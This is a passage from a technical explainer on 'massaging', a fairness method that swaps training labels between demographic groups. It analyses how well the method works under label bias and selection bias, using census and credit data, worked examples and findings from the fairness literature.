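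The overlap between the two rankers' selections should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of M people from the same list would, on average, share a fraction of their members equal to M divided by the length of the list. In the census data, this is about 15% for the women and 21% for the men. An overlap of 40% among the women would be well above chance, but 60% of the women who gained a positive label from one ranker would still not have gained it from the other. Repeating the comparison with one type of model and several random seeds shows how much of the disagreement comes from how the data are split and how ties are broken.

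If the rankers' selections overlap little, averaging each person's position across the rankers should make the selection more stable. It would still be wrong to treat the altered labels as findings about individuals, for example by telling particular women that they were unfairly rejected.

A high overlap is only partly reassuring, because all the rankers learn from the same records. In the earlier example, any good ranker would put the education applicants above the board applicants. A better test is to have experienced assessors judge a sample of the selected files, mixed with files that the rankers did not select, without knowing the recorded outcome or the person's group. If the assessors would have accepted the selected women no more often than other rejected women, the ranker is probably not finding the wrong labels.

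## Training the final classifier and checking its predictions

After the labels have been changed, the final classifier is trained in the ordinary way. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an evaluation of fair classifiers, states the assumption that the classifier's predictions approximate the labels reasonably well. If they do, and the training labels are independent of group membership, the predictions should be close to independent of it too, leaving little or no gap between groups. In practice, some of the gap usually comes back.

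### Why parity in the labels can disappear in the predictions

In each group, the share of positive predictions equals the share of positive labels, plus the share of people who get a positive prediction against a negative label (false positives), minus the share who get a negative prediction against a positive label (false negatives). Massaging makes the two groups' shares of positive labels equal, so in the training data

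parity difference of the predictions = (FP − FN in the favoured group) − (FP − FN in the deprived group)

where FP and FN are the false positives and false negatives as shares of each group. Errors do no harm to parity if they cancel out within each group, or leave the same surplus in both. A classifier can be quite accurate overall without doing either.

Suppose that massaging leaves 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women with a positive label, and that the only attribute besides sex is a profile, A or B.

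| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 50 |
| Men with a positive label | 35 | 5 |
| Women | 20 | 80 |
| Women with a positive label | 14 | 26 |
| Positive labels, both sexes together (%) | 70 | 24 |

A classifier that cannot use sex can learn only the last row. It gives men an average score of 47% and women an average of 33%, so a 14-point gap has returned before anyone makes a decision. In profile B, women have positive labels more often than men, but the classifier has to give both the same score.

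The cut-off then widens the gap. If a score above 50% leads to a positive decision, everyone in profile A is accepted and everyone in profile B is rejected, so 50 men and 20 women are accepted. Letting the classifier use sex would not change who is accepted. In profile B, it would learn a score of 10% for men and 32.5% for women, and the average score would be 40% for both sexes, but everyone in profile B would still be below 50%. With a cut-off of 30%, however, that classifier would accept every woman and only half of the men.

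Smoothing can also bring back a gap. Most learning algorithms are designed to ignore isolated labels that disagree with those of similar records, because such labels are often mistakes or accidents. A relabelled woman's new label may be isolated in the same way. If she is the only person with a positive label among an applicant's seven nearest neighbours, a nearest-neighbour classifier still gives the applicant a negative prediction. Using a ranker should help, because high-scoring women tend to resemble each other and the people who already had positive labels, so the changed labels form clusters that are easier to learn.

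### How much of the gap remains

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, measured the remaining gap in the census income data. She randomly split the data in half, massaged the training half with logistic regression as the ranker, and tested three final classifiers on the other, unaltered half. (Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the attributes into a probability.) None of the classifiers in this table used sex as an input.

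| Final classifier | Training labels | Positive predictions (%) | Accuracy (%) | Parity difference (points) | Share of largest possible gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 20.1 | 84.9 | 17.6 | 59.6 |
| Logistic regression | Massaged | 22.1 | 83.5 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Naive Bayes | Original | 14.4 | 81.4 | 10.9 | 51.3 |
| Naive Bayes | Massaged | 15.4 | 81.5 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
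| Decision tree | Original | 19.6 | 85.0 | 17.9 | 61.8 |
| Decision tree | Massaged | 22.9 | 83.5 | 6.1 | 18.1 |

Massaging reduced the difference for every classifier, but 6 to 7 points remained even though the training labels had none. The test half contains more than 20,000 people, so the sampling error is about half a point, too small to explain the remaining difference.

The last column corrects for a quirk of the parity difference, which shrinks when a classifier makes very few or very many positive predictions. A classifier that rejects everybody has perfect parity. Žliobaitė therefore divides the difference by the largest one possible at the same overall share of positive predictions, which would occur if every member of the favoured group came ahead of every member of the deprived group. If π is the share of positive predictions and α is the favoured group's share of the data, then

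largest possible difference = the smaller of π/α and (1 − π)/(1 − α)

The largest possible gap is about 23 points for the massaged Naive Bayes model and about 34 for the massaged decision tree. Their remaining gaps are similar in points, but the Naive Bayes gap is a much larger share of its maximum.

The table also shows that a swap keeps the total number of positive labels fixed, but not the number of positive decisions. About 24.7% of the people in these data had a positive label, but the Naive Bayes model trained on massaged data gave a positive prediction to only 15.4%. A university using this model to fill places for a quarter of its applicants would have to lower the cut-off, which would change the gap between the groups. When Žliobaitė varied the share of positive predictions, she found that massaging was imprecise at many settings and sometimes overshot, putting the deprived group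 ahead.

### Checking the finished classifier

The result depends on the learner, its inputs and the cut-off, so it has to be measured each time. A reliable check has four steps.

1. Set aside the test data before training the ranker or changing any labels.
2. Massage only the training data.
3. Apply the final classifier to the test records, using the cut-off that real decisions will use.
4. Report each group's share of positive predictions, the parity difference, the overall share of positive predictions and the accuracy, next to the same figures for a classifier trained on the original labels.

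Massaging the whole dataset before splitting it would make the test unreliable. The ranker would have been trained on the test labels, and some of those labels would have been changed based on its rankings. The final classifier's predictions would then count as correct when they matched the changed labels.

In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves once as the test set, the engineer has to repeat the massaging in every round. Kamiran and Calders divided their data into ten folds. In each round they massaged nine folds, trained the classifier on them and stored its predictions for the tenth, which they left unchanged. After ten rounds they had one prediction for every person, and they calculated the accuracy and the parity difference from all the predictions together.

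Calculating the parity difference of the predictions requires each person's group but not their label, so one can keep measuring it after the classifier goes into use, long before anyone knows who repaid a loan or did well in a job. This is worth doing because conditions change. In a master's thesis, Vegter (2021) found that the mitigation methods she considered are tuned to the amount of bias in the training data and cannot adjust when the test data has a different amount.

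The cut-off should be checked separately. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, assume that cases arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer, so the cut-off has to be fixed in advance. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, built a tool that tries every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 and records accuracy and several fairness measures at each. They used it to test reweighing, and on the census data the parity difference stayed closer to zero across the range than it did without reweighing, though it still fluctuated somewhat. The same test would work for massaging. If the engineer uses it to choose a cut-off, they should run it on a separate validation set, because a cut-off chosen to look good on the test set will probably do less well on new people.

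Small test sets can make a remaining gap impossible to interpret. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (Fish, Kun and Lelkes, 2016) quotes a result on the German credit data from *Classifying without discriminating*, the first massaging paper. The labels favour people aged 25 or over by 13 points. After massaging, the gap in the predictions was 3.3 points and the error rate was 27.6%. But the dataset has only 1,000 people, and the 2016 paper's figures for the two age groups imply that about 160 of them are under 25. Even if all 1,000 served as test cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, so the true gap could easily be zero or 10 points.

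### The experiments of 2012

Kamiran and Calders left the German credit data out of their 2012 experiments and used three larger datasets: the census income data, Communities and Crimes, and the Dutch census. Each of the 1,994 records in Communities and Crimes describes an American community rather than a person. The task is to predict whether the community has a high or low rate of violent crime, and the sensitive attribute is whether the Black share of its population exceeds a threshold. The Dutch census data had 60,420 records after Kamiran and Calders removed minors, people with unknown professions and some middle-level professions. Removing those middle-level professions probably made prestigious and low-level occupations easier to tell apart.

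Kamiran and Calders combined both rankers, Naive Bayes and the seven-neighbour model, with each of five final classifiers: Naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour models with one, three and seven neighbours. They ran all the learners with the default settings of Weka, a machine-learning toolkit. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on unaltered data, on data without the sensitive attribute and its closest proxies, and on data prepared by reweighing and two sampling methods.

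On the census data, the best combinations of accuracy and parity came from massaging and from preferential sampling, which duplicates or removes records near the decision boundary without changing labels. Reweighing did somewhat worse. On the other two datasets, the methods considerably reduced a gap of around 40 points with little loss of accuracy. Kamiran and Calders also ran every experiment with a classifier that could use the sensitive attribute when predicting, and the results on the census data were very similar.

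The paper plots its results for massaging and gives exact figures in its text only for preferential sampling. Its most striking result, a fall in the parity difference from 17.93 points to 0.11 for the seven-neighbour classifier on the census data, is therefore not evidence for massaging. Žliobaitė's table better shows what massaging achieves on these data, although it covers only one ranker and one random split.

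### Noise-sensitive and noise-resistant learners

Kamiran and Calders noticed that massaging reduced both the parity difference and the accuracy more when the final classifier was a decision tree than when it was Naive Bayes. They suspected this was because decision trees are less stable, meaning that they change more when a few training labels change. A handful of labels can alter an early split in a tree and everything below it, but they have little effect on Naive Bayes because it averages over many records.

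To test this, Kamiran and Calders needed a classifier whose stability they could adjust, so they chose the nearest-neighbour model. With one neighbour, a relabelled record determines the prediction for every new applicant whose nearest neighbour is that record. With 19, at least ten neighbours must have positive labels for a positive prediction, so a few changed labels are easily outvoted. Kamiran and Calders used Naive Bayes as the ranker and raised the number of neighbours, k, from 1 to 19 in steps of two. The parity difference and the accuracy both increased with k. The effect was modest, with plotted differences between −0.5 and 4 points and accuracies between 79.8% and 81.8%.

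They conclude that an unstable learner is better when the priority is a small gap, and a stable one when the priority is accuracy. The evidence is stronger for the claim about the gap. Accuracy often rises with k even on unmassaged data, because a prediction based on a single neighbour reproduces any noise in that neighbour's record. The experiment needed a second series on the original labels to show how much of the gain in accuracy came from ignoring the changed ones.

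Later results fit the rule only loosely. In Žliobaitė's test, the decision tree left the smallest gap, but logistic regression, a stable method, was within a point of it. Fish and colleagues tried a simpler version of massaging on the census data. They gave positive labels to randomly chosen women, without using a ranker or taking any positive labels from men. The remaining gap was 2.6 points with logistic regression, 3.8 with AdaBoost, which combines many very simple rules, and 8.0 with a support vector machine. The support vector machine could draw much more complicated boundaries than logistic regression, but it left a gap three times as large. A learner's flexibility is therefore a poor guide to how much of the new parity its predictions will reproduce.

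The evidence for more modern learners is encouraging but thin. Vegter judged massaging or reweighing with XGBoost to be the best option, based on predictive performance, the reduction in unfairness and sensitivity to changes in the data. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used neural networks as the final classifiers on artificial data with known biases, and found that massaging and the other standard methods were generally effective at reaching parity. The networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training and makes it harder to memorise individual labels, so a learner with some resistance to noise can still learn the changed labels. However, in most of these tests the undistorted attributes were independent of group membership, and parity is much easier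 to reach without proxies.

An engineer can repeat the k experiment with any learner. For a decision tree, the setting to vary is the minimum number of records in a branch, and for a neural network or logistic regression it is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Engineers usually choose these settings to maximise accuracy on validation data. If the validation labels are the original ones, this tends to select a model that smooths over the changed labels and undoes part of the massaging. An engineer who also records the parity difference for each setting can see this effect and decide how much accuracy to give up.

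### What parity costs in accuracy

In Kamiran and Calders's formula for randomly changing a finished classifier's predictions, each change loses an average of 2 × accuracy − 1 correct answers. The number of changes is proportional to the reduction in parity difference, so accuracy falls linearly as the difference shrinks. For a classifier with 85% accuracy on the census data, removing each point of parity difference lowers accuracy by about 0.31 points if the total number of positive predictions stays fixed.

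Using scores reduces the accuracy lost in the early changes. If the scores are calibrated, a negative prediction for a woman with a score of 48% is right 52% of the time, so reversing it loses 0.04 correct predictions on average. Reversing the prediction for a woman with a score of 10% loses 0.8. If people are spread evenly over the scores near the boundary and the changes work outwards from it, the total loss grows with the square of the number of changes, so closing half the gap loses a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it. Kamiran and Calders expect the curve to become a straight line again at the far end, where only near-certain predictions are left to change.

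Fish and colleagues compared the two approaches on the census data. In one, they reversed negative predictions for randomly chosen women, and in the other they lowered the cut-off for women until the gap closed. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the size of the parity difference in points.

| Classifier | Unchanged | Random changes | Lower cut-off for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 85.3%, 16.9 | 79.9%, 0.5 | 81.3%, 0.4 |
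| Logistic regression | 85.2%, 19.7 | 79.2%, 0.4 | 82.0%, 0.6 |
| AdaBoost | 84.7%, 18.6 | 79.2%, 0.9 | 81.8%, 0.1 |

Random changes cost between 5.4 and 6.0 points of accuracy, and changes guided by scores cost between 2.9 and 4.0.

The random changes also reduced accuracy by more than the theory predicts. When only the smaller group's predictions change, Kamiran and Calders's formula predicts the loss by multiplying the reduction in the gap by that group's share of the data and by 2 × accuracy − 1. For logistic regression this gives 4.5 points, but Fish and colleagues measured 6.0. The formula assumes that the reversed predictions are no more likely to be right than the others. But only about 11% of the women in the data have a positive label, so a negative prediction for a woman is right about nine times in ten or more, and reversing it lowers accuracy more than reversing an average prediction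 would.

Massaging changes training labels instead of predictions, so neither calculation applies to it exactly. Kamiran and Calders treat separate cut-offs as an upper limit that massaging can approach but not beat, because its final classifier cannot use the sensitive attribute. Judging by Žliobaitė's figures, massaging probably gets at least part of the benefit of using scores. With logistic regression, it removed 10.7 points of the gap and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with the 3.3 expected from the straight line. With the decision tree, it removed 11.8 points and lowered accuracy by 1.5, compared with an expected 3.7. The Naive Bayes model lost no accuracy. However, removing the last 6 or 7 points of the gap would probably reduce accuracy more per point.

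### Accuracy against doubtful labels

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the recorded labels. In the census data, the labels record people's incomes, so lower accuracy means more wrong predictions about income. In a hiring dataset, some labels may record unfair rejections, so lower accuracy may mean fewer wrong decisions. Suppose a test set has 1,000 applicants, including 50 women whom employers wrongly rejected, and all the other labels are fair. A classifier that gave everyone the outcome they deserved would have an accuracy of 95%, while one that reproduced every label, including the 50 unjust rejections, would have an accuracy of 100%.

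Kamiran and Calders concede that scoring classifiers against biased labels is a weakness, and it can change which method seems best. When Adriaensen and colleagues scored their classifiers this way, massaging and the other standard methods wrongly appeared to outperform a method that modelled the bias directly.

A low error rate and a small statistical parity gap don't show that the ranker chose the right people to relabel. Fish and colleagues tested a version of massaging that chooses people at random. On the German credit data, with logistic regression as the final classifier, it had an error rate of 26.3% and left a gap of 2.0 points, both slightly better than the published result for massaging with a ranker. The dataset is too small for the difference to mean much, but random selection plainly ignores who deserved a better label. The accuracy column in a report on massaging should be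 headed "agreement with past decisions" unless someone has established the test labels independently of the people who made those decisions.

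## When the labels are biased: what massaging can repair

Changing labels makes most sense when the labels themselves are wrong. Working out how much massaging can repair requires specifying what the right labels would have been and how the wrong ones came about. Favier and colleagues start from a fair world, a population in which everyone has the label they should have. They treat the available data as a distorted record of that world and aim for a classifier that would make accurate decisions in the fair world.

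### A model of label bias

Favier and colleagues model label bias as flipping a share u of each group's deserved positive labels and a share v of its deserved negative ones, leaving the rest of each record unchanged. A biased employer might produce a high u among women, a high v among men, or both. They acknowledge that they assume the error rates depend on nothing else about a person to simplify the mathematics.

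A classifier has the same parity difference in the record as in the fair world, because the people and their attributes are the same in both. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone with a master's degree, which is 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The difference is 10 percentage points whatever labels those people have.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a similar result for classifiers that use a separate cut-off score for each group. They consider two kinds of error: negative labels for qualified members of the disadvantaged group, and positive labels for unqualified members of the advantaged group. Cut-offs that give parity on the biased data also give parity on correct data, whichever kind of error occurred. But cut-offs that give equal true positive rates (the same share of qualified people accepted in each group) on the biased data also do so on correct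 data only if the errors are against the disadvantaged group, and in general not if they favour the advantaged one. The reverse is true for equal false positive rates.

Parity is therefore a sound target under label bias, provided that the fair world has parity too. Favier and colleagues also claim that any model that minimises the parity difference will then approach the fair distribution. That is too strong, because a lottery that accepts half of each group also achieves parity. Giving the positive decisions to the right people takes more than parity, and massaging relies mainly on the ranker for this.

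### How likely a negative label is to be wrong

The ranker helps because a negative label is more suspicious for some people than for others. Consider women with a fair probability p of deserving a positive label, and suppose that the only errors among women are lost positive labels. A share u × p of these women have a negative label by mistake, and a share 1 − p have one correctly. So

probability that a negative label is wrong = u × p / (u × p + 1 − p)

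If 30% of deserved positive labels are lost, this gives the following figures.

| Fair probability (%) | Share with a positive label in the record (%) | Chance that a negative label is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 63 | 73 |
| 80 | 56 | 55 |
| 50 | 35 | 23 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 |

Both columns rise with the fair probability, so a ranker that learns the recorded shares correctly will start with the negative labels most likely to be wrong. This doesn't require an estimate of how many labels are wrong. In the favoured group, the positive labels most likely to be wrong are those of people with low fair probabilities. If 30% of undeserving men and all deserving men have a positive label, that label is wrong 73% of the time for men with a fair probability of 10%, and 23% of the time for men with a fair probability of 50%.

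The formula also implies that a negative label is more likely wrong than right only if p is above 1/(1 + u), which is 77% in this example. Massaging has no rule that stops it at this threshold, so if there are too few women above 77% to reach parity, it will also relabel women whose negative labels are probably correct.

Choosing at random would be much worse. If half of all women deserve a positive label, the formula applies to the whole group with p = 50%, and a randomly chosen negative label is wrong only 23% of the time.

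### Errors in both directions and errors against one group

Massaging may be unable to repair the data even with a perfect ranker, which places everyone who deserves a positive label above everyone who does not. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have positive labels in the record. The parity difference is 20 points, so massaging swaps the labels of 10 pairs and leaves each group with 50 positive labels.

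If the fair rate is 50% in both groups, 10 women have lost a positive label they deserved and 10 men have one they didn't. Massaging promotes exactly those women and demotes exactly those men, so every label is now right.

If the fair rate is 60% in both groups, the men's original labels were correct and 20 women were denied a positive label they deserved. Massaging gives the label to 10 of those women but takes a deserved one away from 10 men. The errors are now shared equally between men and women, which may be worth something, but the total number of wrong labels is still 20.

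The following is simple arithmetic, not a published finding, but it holds for groups of any size. Let L be the number of people in the deprived group who lost a deserved positive label, and G the number in the favoured group who gained an undeserved one, and suppose there are no other errors. If the fair world has parity, these errors account for the whole parity difference:

Δ = L/d + G/f

Substituting this into the formula for the number of swaps gives

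M = Δ × d × f / n = (L × f + G × d) / n

Since d + f = n, M is a weighted average of L and G and must lie between them. A perfect ranker leaves |L − M| wrong labels in the deprived group and |G − M| in the favoured group. Because M lies between L and G, these two distances add up to the distance between L and G. Apart from rounding, therefore,

wrong labels before = L + G

wrong labels after = |L − G|

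If the only errors are against one group, G is zero and both numbers equal L. An imperfect ranker can't improve on this, because every demotion makes a correct label wrong and each promotion corrects at most one wrong label. The same is true if the only errors are undeserved positive labels in the favoured group.

For the 100 men and 100 women, the result depends entirely on the fair rate.

| Fair rate in both groups (%) | Women who lost a label | Men who gained one | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
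|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 55 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Massaging keeps the total number of positive labels fixed, so it can repair everything only if the bias also left that total unchanged, that is, if L equals G.

If the errors are all against the deprived group, promotion alone is the right repair. It takes Δ × d promotions, or 20 in the example with a fair rate of 60%. With a perfect ranker, this makes every label right, but the number of positive labels rises from 100 to 120. An organisation that can't make 120 positive decisions will have to turn down some people who deserve one.

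How the bias arose suggests which case applies. When a university has a fixed number of places, rejecting a deserving woman leaves a place for somebody else. If undeserving men got the places that deserving women lost, L and G are equal. But a lender with a fixed standard can reject qualified women without accepting any unqualified men. So massaging suits past decisions about scarce places better than those about who met a standard, even if the organisation now wants to keep the total number of acceptances fixed for financial reasons.

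### Testing whether label bias could explain the data

The recorded labels aren't enough to determine the fair rate, but they can sometimes rule out the joint hypothesis that the labels are biased and that a fair world would have parity. Favier and colleagues derive a test for this by assuming that error rates are constant within a group.

If a share u of all deserving women lose their positive label, then even among the strongest candidates no more than 1 − u can have one in the record. Suppose that the best-performing kind of woman has a positive label two thirds of the time. Then at most a third of deserved labels were lost, which limits how far the women's fair rate can be above their recorded rate. The same argument for negative labels gives a lower limit. For each group,

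fair rate ≤ share of positive labels in the group / highest share of positive labels in any profile

fair rate ≥ 1 − share of negative labels in the group / highest share of negative labels in any profile

where a profile is a combination of attributes. The data pass if at least one fair rate lies within the limits of both groups. One of the invented datasets that Favier and colleagues use has a single attribute besides sex.

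| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

No man with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label, and every man with a doctorate has one. Random flips at a constant rate would have changed both figures, so the men's labels must be right and their fair rate must be 71%. The women's fair rate must lie between 27% and 41%, which is 27% divided by two thirds. No fair rate fits both groups, so the data fail.

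The same table could also arise if men and women with the same degree were equally likely to deserve a positive label, but a third of the deserving women were recorded as negative. This fits exactly, because the women's recorded share of positive labels is two thirds of the men's at every level (0% and 0%, 50% and 75%, 67% and 100%). Under this explanation, 15 of the 37 women deserve a positive label, and only 5 labels are wrong. Massaging would swap the labels of 11 pairs. If it ranks people by degree within each sex, it corrects the 5 wrong labels, but it also gives undeserved positive labels to 6 women and takes deserved ones from 11 men, which raises the number of wrong labels from 5 to 17.

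Even when a dataset passes the test, the fair rate can remain uncertain. In a second invented dataset, 56% of men and 44% of women have positive labels, and any fair rate from 33% to 67% is possible. Massaging would bring both groups to 50%, but nothing in the data makes that rate more likely than 40% or 60%. Favier and colleagues conclude that the true error rate can't be identified without outside information.

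They also acknowledge that the test requires knowing the exact recorded probability for every profile, and that its conditions are unrealistically strict. The women's upper limit in the first dataset depends on just nine women with doctorates. Real data also tend to contain some people whose outcome is almost certain. In the census income data, for example, some kinds of men almost never have a high income, so the lower limit for the fair rate is the men's recorded rate of 30.4%. As the women's recorded rate is 10.9%, the data can pass only if no kind of woman has a positive label more than 36% of the time. Women with, say, a professional degree and a full-time job seem very likely to exceed that.

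The same reasoning casts doubt on the case in which massaging works best. If undeserving men gain a positive label at a constant rate of 20%, at least 20% of even the least qualified men must have one. Few employers are biased this way. An engineer can check by finding the kind of man with the lowest share of positive labels. If that share is close to zero, either undeserved positive labels are rare or they go mainly to men who were nearly good enough, which contradicts the assumption of a constant rate.

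In other models of label bias, the errors can depend on merit. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the person assigning the labels is biased but trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. If the true labels satisfy parity, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. For example, halving women's odds turns true probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% into 82%, 33% and 11%, so the strongest candidates lose the smallest share of their positive labels.

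The order of the women stays the same, which helps the ranker, but their negative labels are less likely to be wrong. If lost positive labels are the only errors, a negative label is never wrong more than half the time, and is wrong 45% of the time for women with a fair probability of 90%. Massaging would therefore damage more labels than it repaired. Jiang and Nachum correct the bias by weighting the examples, without changing the labels.

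Legast and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the deprived group's scores, such as exam grades, add random noise to everyone's scores, and then apply a pass mark. Apart from the noise, this is the fixed penalty that Žliobaitė and colleagues assume. It suits massaging for the same reason, because a ranker that orders people by merit puts the wrongly failed women at the top of the promotion list.

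### Wrong labels and wrong decisions

Counting wrong labels is a harsh way to judge massaging, because the final classifier learns how often people with certain attributes have a positive label rather than each person's label. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out if they affect people with similar attributes.

Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group are strong candidates, who have an 80% probability of deserving a positive label, and the rest are weak candidates, who have a 20% probability. The labels could be biased in both directions, so that a fifth of the deserving women have a negative label and a fifth of the undeserving men have a positive one. Or they could be biased only against women, so that two fifths of the deserving women have a negative label and the men's labels are right. In both cases, the parity difference is 20 points and massaging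 swaps 10 pairs. The table gives the percentage with a positive label, assuming that the ranker places strong candidates above weak ones.

| | Fair | Both directions, before | Both directions, after | Women only, before | Women only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong women | 80 | 64 | 84 | 48 | 68 |
| Weak women | 20 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Strong men | 80 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| Weak men | 20 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 0 |

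With errors in both directions, massaging brings all four figures to within 4 points of the fair ones. But the number of wrong labels rises slightly, from 20 to about 22, because the ranker can't distinguish strong women who were wrongly rejected from those who were correctly rejected. Relabelling people at random would raise the number to about 33 and blur the difference between strong and weak candidates, whose shares would become 70% and 30%.

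With errors against women only, the number of wrong labels rises from 20 to about 28, but the decisions improve greatly. Suppose that the final classifier can tell men from women through proxies and accepts anyone with a score above 50%. Trained on the original labels, it rejects every woman, because even strong women have a positive label only 48% of the time. Trained on the massaged labels, it accepts all the strong candidates of both sexes and none of the weak ones, exactly as it would with fair labels. (A classifier with no proxies for sex would have done this anyway, because 64% of strong candidates have a positive label when men and women are combined.)

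This success depends on the large gap between strong and weak candidates. Scores usually vary more smoothly, so some candidates are always close to the cut-off. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when the errors are all against the disadvantaged group, the most profitable cut-offs with parity are too high for both groups. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and each group's fair probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Suppose also that 40% of the positive labels women deserve are recorded as negative, and that the aim is to match as many recorded labels as possible. Without a parity requirement, the best cut-offs accept 50% of men and 17% of women. With parity, they accept 37.5% of each group, whereas with fair labels they would accept 50% of each. Parity increases the number of women accepted, but people of both sexes with fair probabilities between 50% and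 62.5% are wrongly rejected.

Their theorem is about classifiers trained under a parity requirement, not massaging, but its result has a similar cause to the 20 wrong labels that remain when the fair rate is 60%. Requiring equal rates doesn't restore the positive labels missing from the total.

### Blum and Stangl's objection

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, are much less favourable to parity. They ask which fairness requirements let an algorithm trained on biased data find the best classifier for the fair world. They conclude that equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) works under a wide range of conditions, while demographic parity (statistical parity) is "inadequate".

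In their model, each deserving member of the disadvantaged group loses the positive label with probability ν, and all other labels are correct. They also assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and misclassifies a share η of each. The fair world therefore has parity, as in the model of Favier and colleagues. The example with errors against women only is a case of this model, with η = 20% and ν = 40%.

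The apparent contradiction comes from a different assumption about who is in the data. To show that parity fails, Blum and Stangl use an example of selection bias, in which half of the disadvantaged group's positive cases are missing from the data. If half of the group was originally positive, only a third of those who remain are. The best classifier then accepts half of the advantaged group and a third of the disadvantaged group, so a parity requirement rules it out. When labels are flipped but nobody is missing, the best classifier still accepts half of each group and satisfies parity. Blum and Stangl say that parity has "similar limitations" under labelling bias, but they give no example, and their own assumptions imply that the best classifier meets the requirement.

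Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, point out that Blum and Stangl had only a specific example against parity, and they work out exactly when a parity requirement leads to the best classifier. If r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population and nobody is missing, their conditions simplify to

1 − 2η > 2 × r × ν × (1 − η)

Blum and Stangl's condition for equal opportunity under labelling bias simplifies to the same inequality. Parity therefore finds the best classifier in exactly the same cases as equal opportunity, the requirement they recommend, and their negative verdict on parity doesn't hold when label bias is the only bias. In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.32, so parity would find the best classifier. With groups of equal size and the same η, it would fail only if at least 75% of deserved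 positive labels were lost, because rejecting everybody would then agree with the biased labels at least as well as accepting the strong candidates.

Massaging also differs from a parity requirement, because it brings the labels to parity and then lets the algorithm learn freely. Blum and Stangl make the same distinction for weights. They prove that weighting the disadvantaged group's positive examples until both groups have the same share of positives, and then training without any requirement, recovers the best classifier under labelling bias. They don't analyse massaging. In the example with equal groups, massaging would lead to the right decisions for any ν below 100%, as long as the ranker still placed the strong women first. If women were 80% of the population, this would hold only for ν below 50%, because men would have too few positive labels to transfer.

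## When the sample is biased: why massaging fails

Under selection bias every label is right but some people are missing, so massaging has no wrong labels to correct. Each swap replaces two correct labels, one positive and one negative, with wrong ones. A better ranker can't prevent this, because everyone on the promotion and demotion lists is already labelled correctly. If every case in the Dutch fraud register had been genuine, massaging it would have cleared some foreign residents who had committed fraud and labelled an equal number of honest Dutch nationals as fraudsters.

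False labels can lead to good decisions, for example when the original errors are all against women. So we also need to work out what a classifier learns from the altered data.

### A model of selection bias

Favier and colleagues assume that people from the fair world enter the data with a probability that depends only on their group and their true label. The effect is easiest to describe with odds, the number of positive cases for each negative one. A probability of 80% means odds of 4, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1. For each group, let

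δ = P(in the data | positive) / P(in the data | negative)

Then, for people with any given attributes,

odds in the data = δ × fair odds

If 500 women have a fair probability of 80%, 400 are positive and 100 are negative. If half of the positive women are missing from the sample, 200 positive and 100 negative women remain, so the odds fall from 4 to 2. The odds also halve for women with other attributes and for women as a whole.

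Only the ratio matters, so too many negative cases have the same effect on the odds as too few positive ones. If women with positive and negative labels are missing at the same rate, δ is 1 and the odds are right, however few women remain. This kind of under-representation seems to do much less harm. When Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women from the census training data, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates grew only from 8 points to 9.

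δ can also be above 1. Legast and colleagues give the example of jobs in male-dominated fields, where women with weaker qualifications may be less likely to apply than similarly qualified men. The women in the data are then stronger than women in general, which can hide a gap or reverse it.

The assumption that nothing else affects who is in the data is a strong one. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses data in which a label exists only for people who received a particular decision. For instance, a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Who has a label then depends on everything the bank considered, so the simple formula with one δ per group may not hold.

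### Why a fair model shows a gap

Suppose a population contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Half of each group are strong candidates, who have an 80% probability of being positive, and the rest are weak candidates, who have a 20% probability. Half of the positive women are missing from the data.

| | In the population | In the data | Positive in the data | Share positive in the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
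| Strong women | 500 | 300 | 200 | 66.7 |
| Weak women | 500 | 450 | 50 | 11.1 |
| Strong men | 500 | 500 | 400 | 80.0 |
| Weak men | 500 | 500 | 100 | 20.0 |

In the data, a third of the women and half of the men have a positive label. Massaging therefore swaps

M = 0.1667 × 750 × 1,000 / 1,750 ≈ 71.4

or 72 pairs after rounding up, which makes 144 true labels false.

A fair model would give every strong candidate a score of 80% and every weak candidate a score of 20%. In the population, both groups would have an average score of 50%. Among the people in the data, the average is still 50% for men, but for women it is

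(300 × 80% + 450 × 20%) / 750 = 44%

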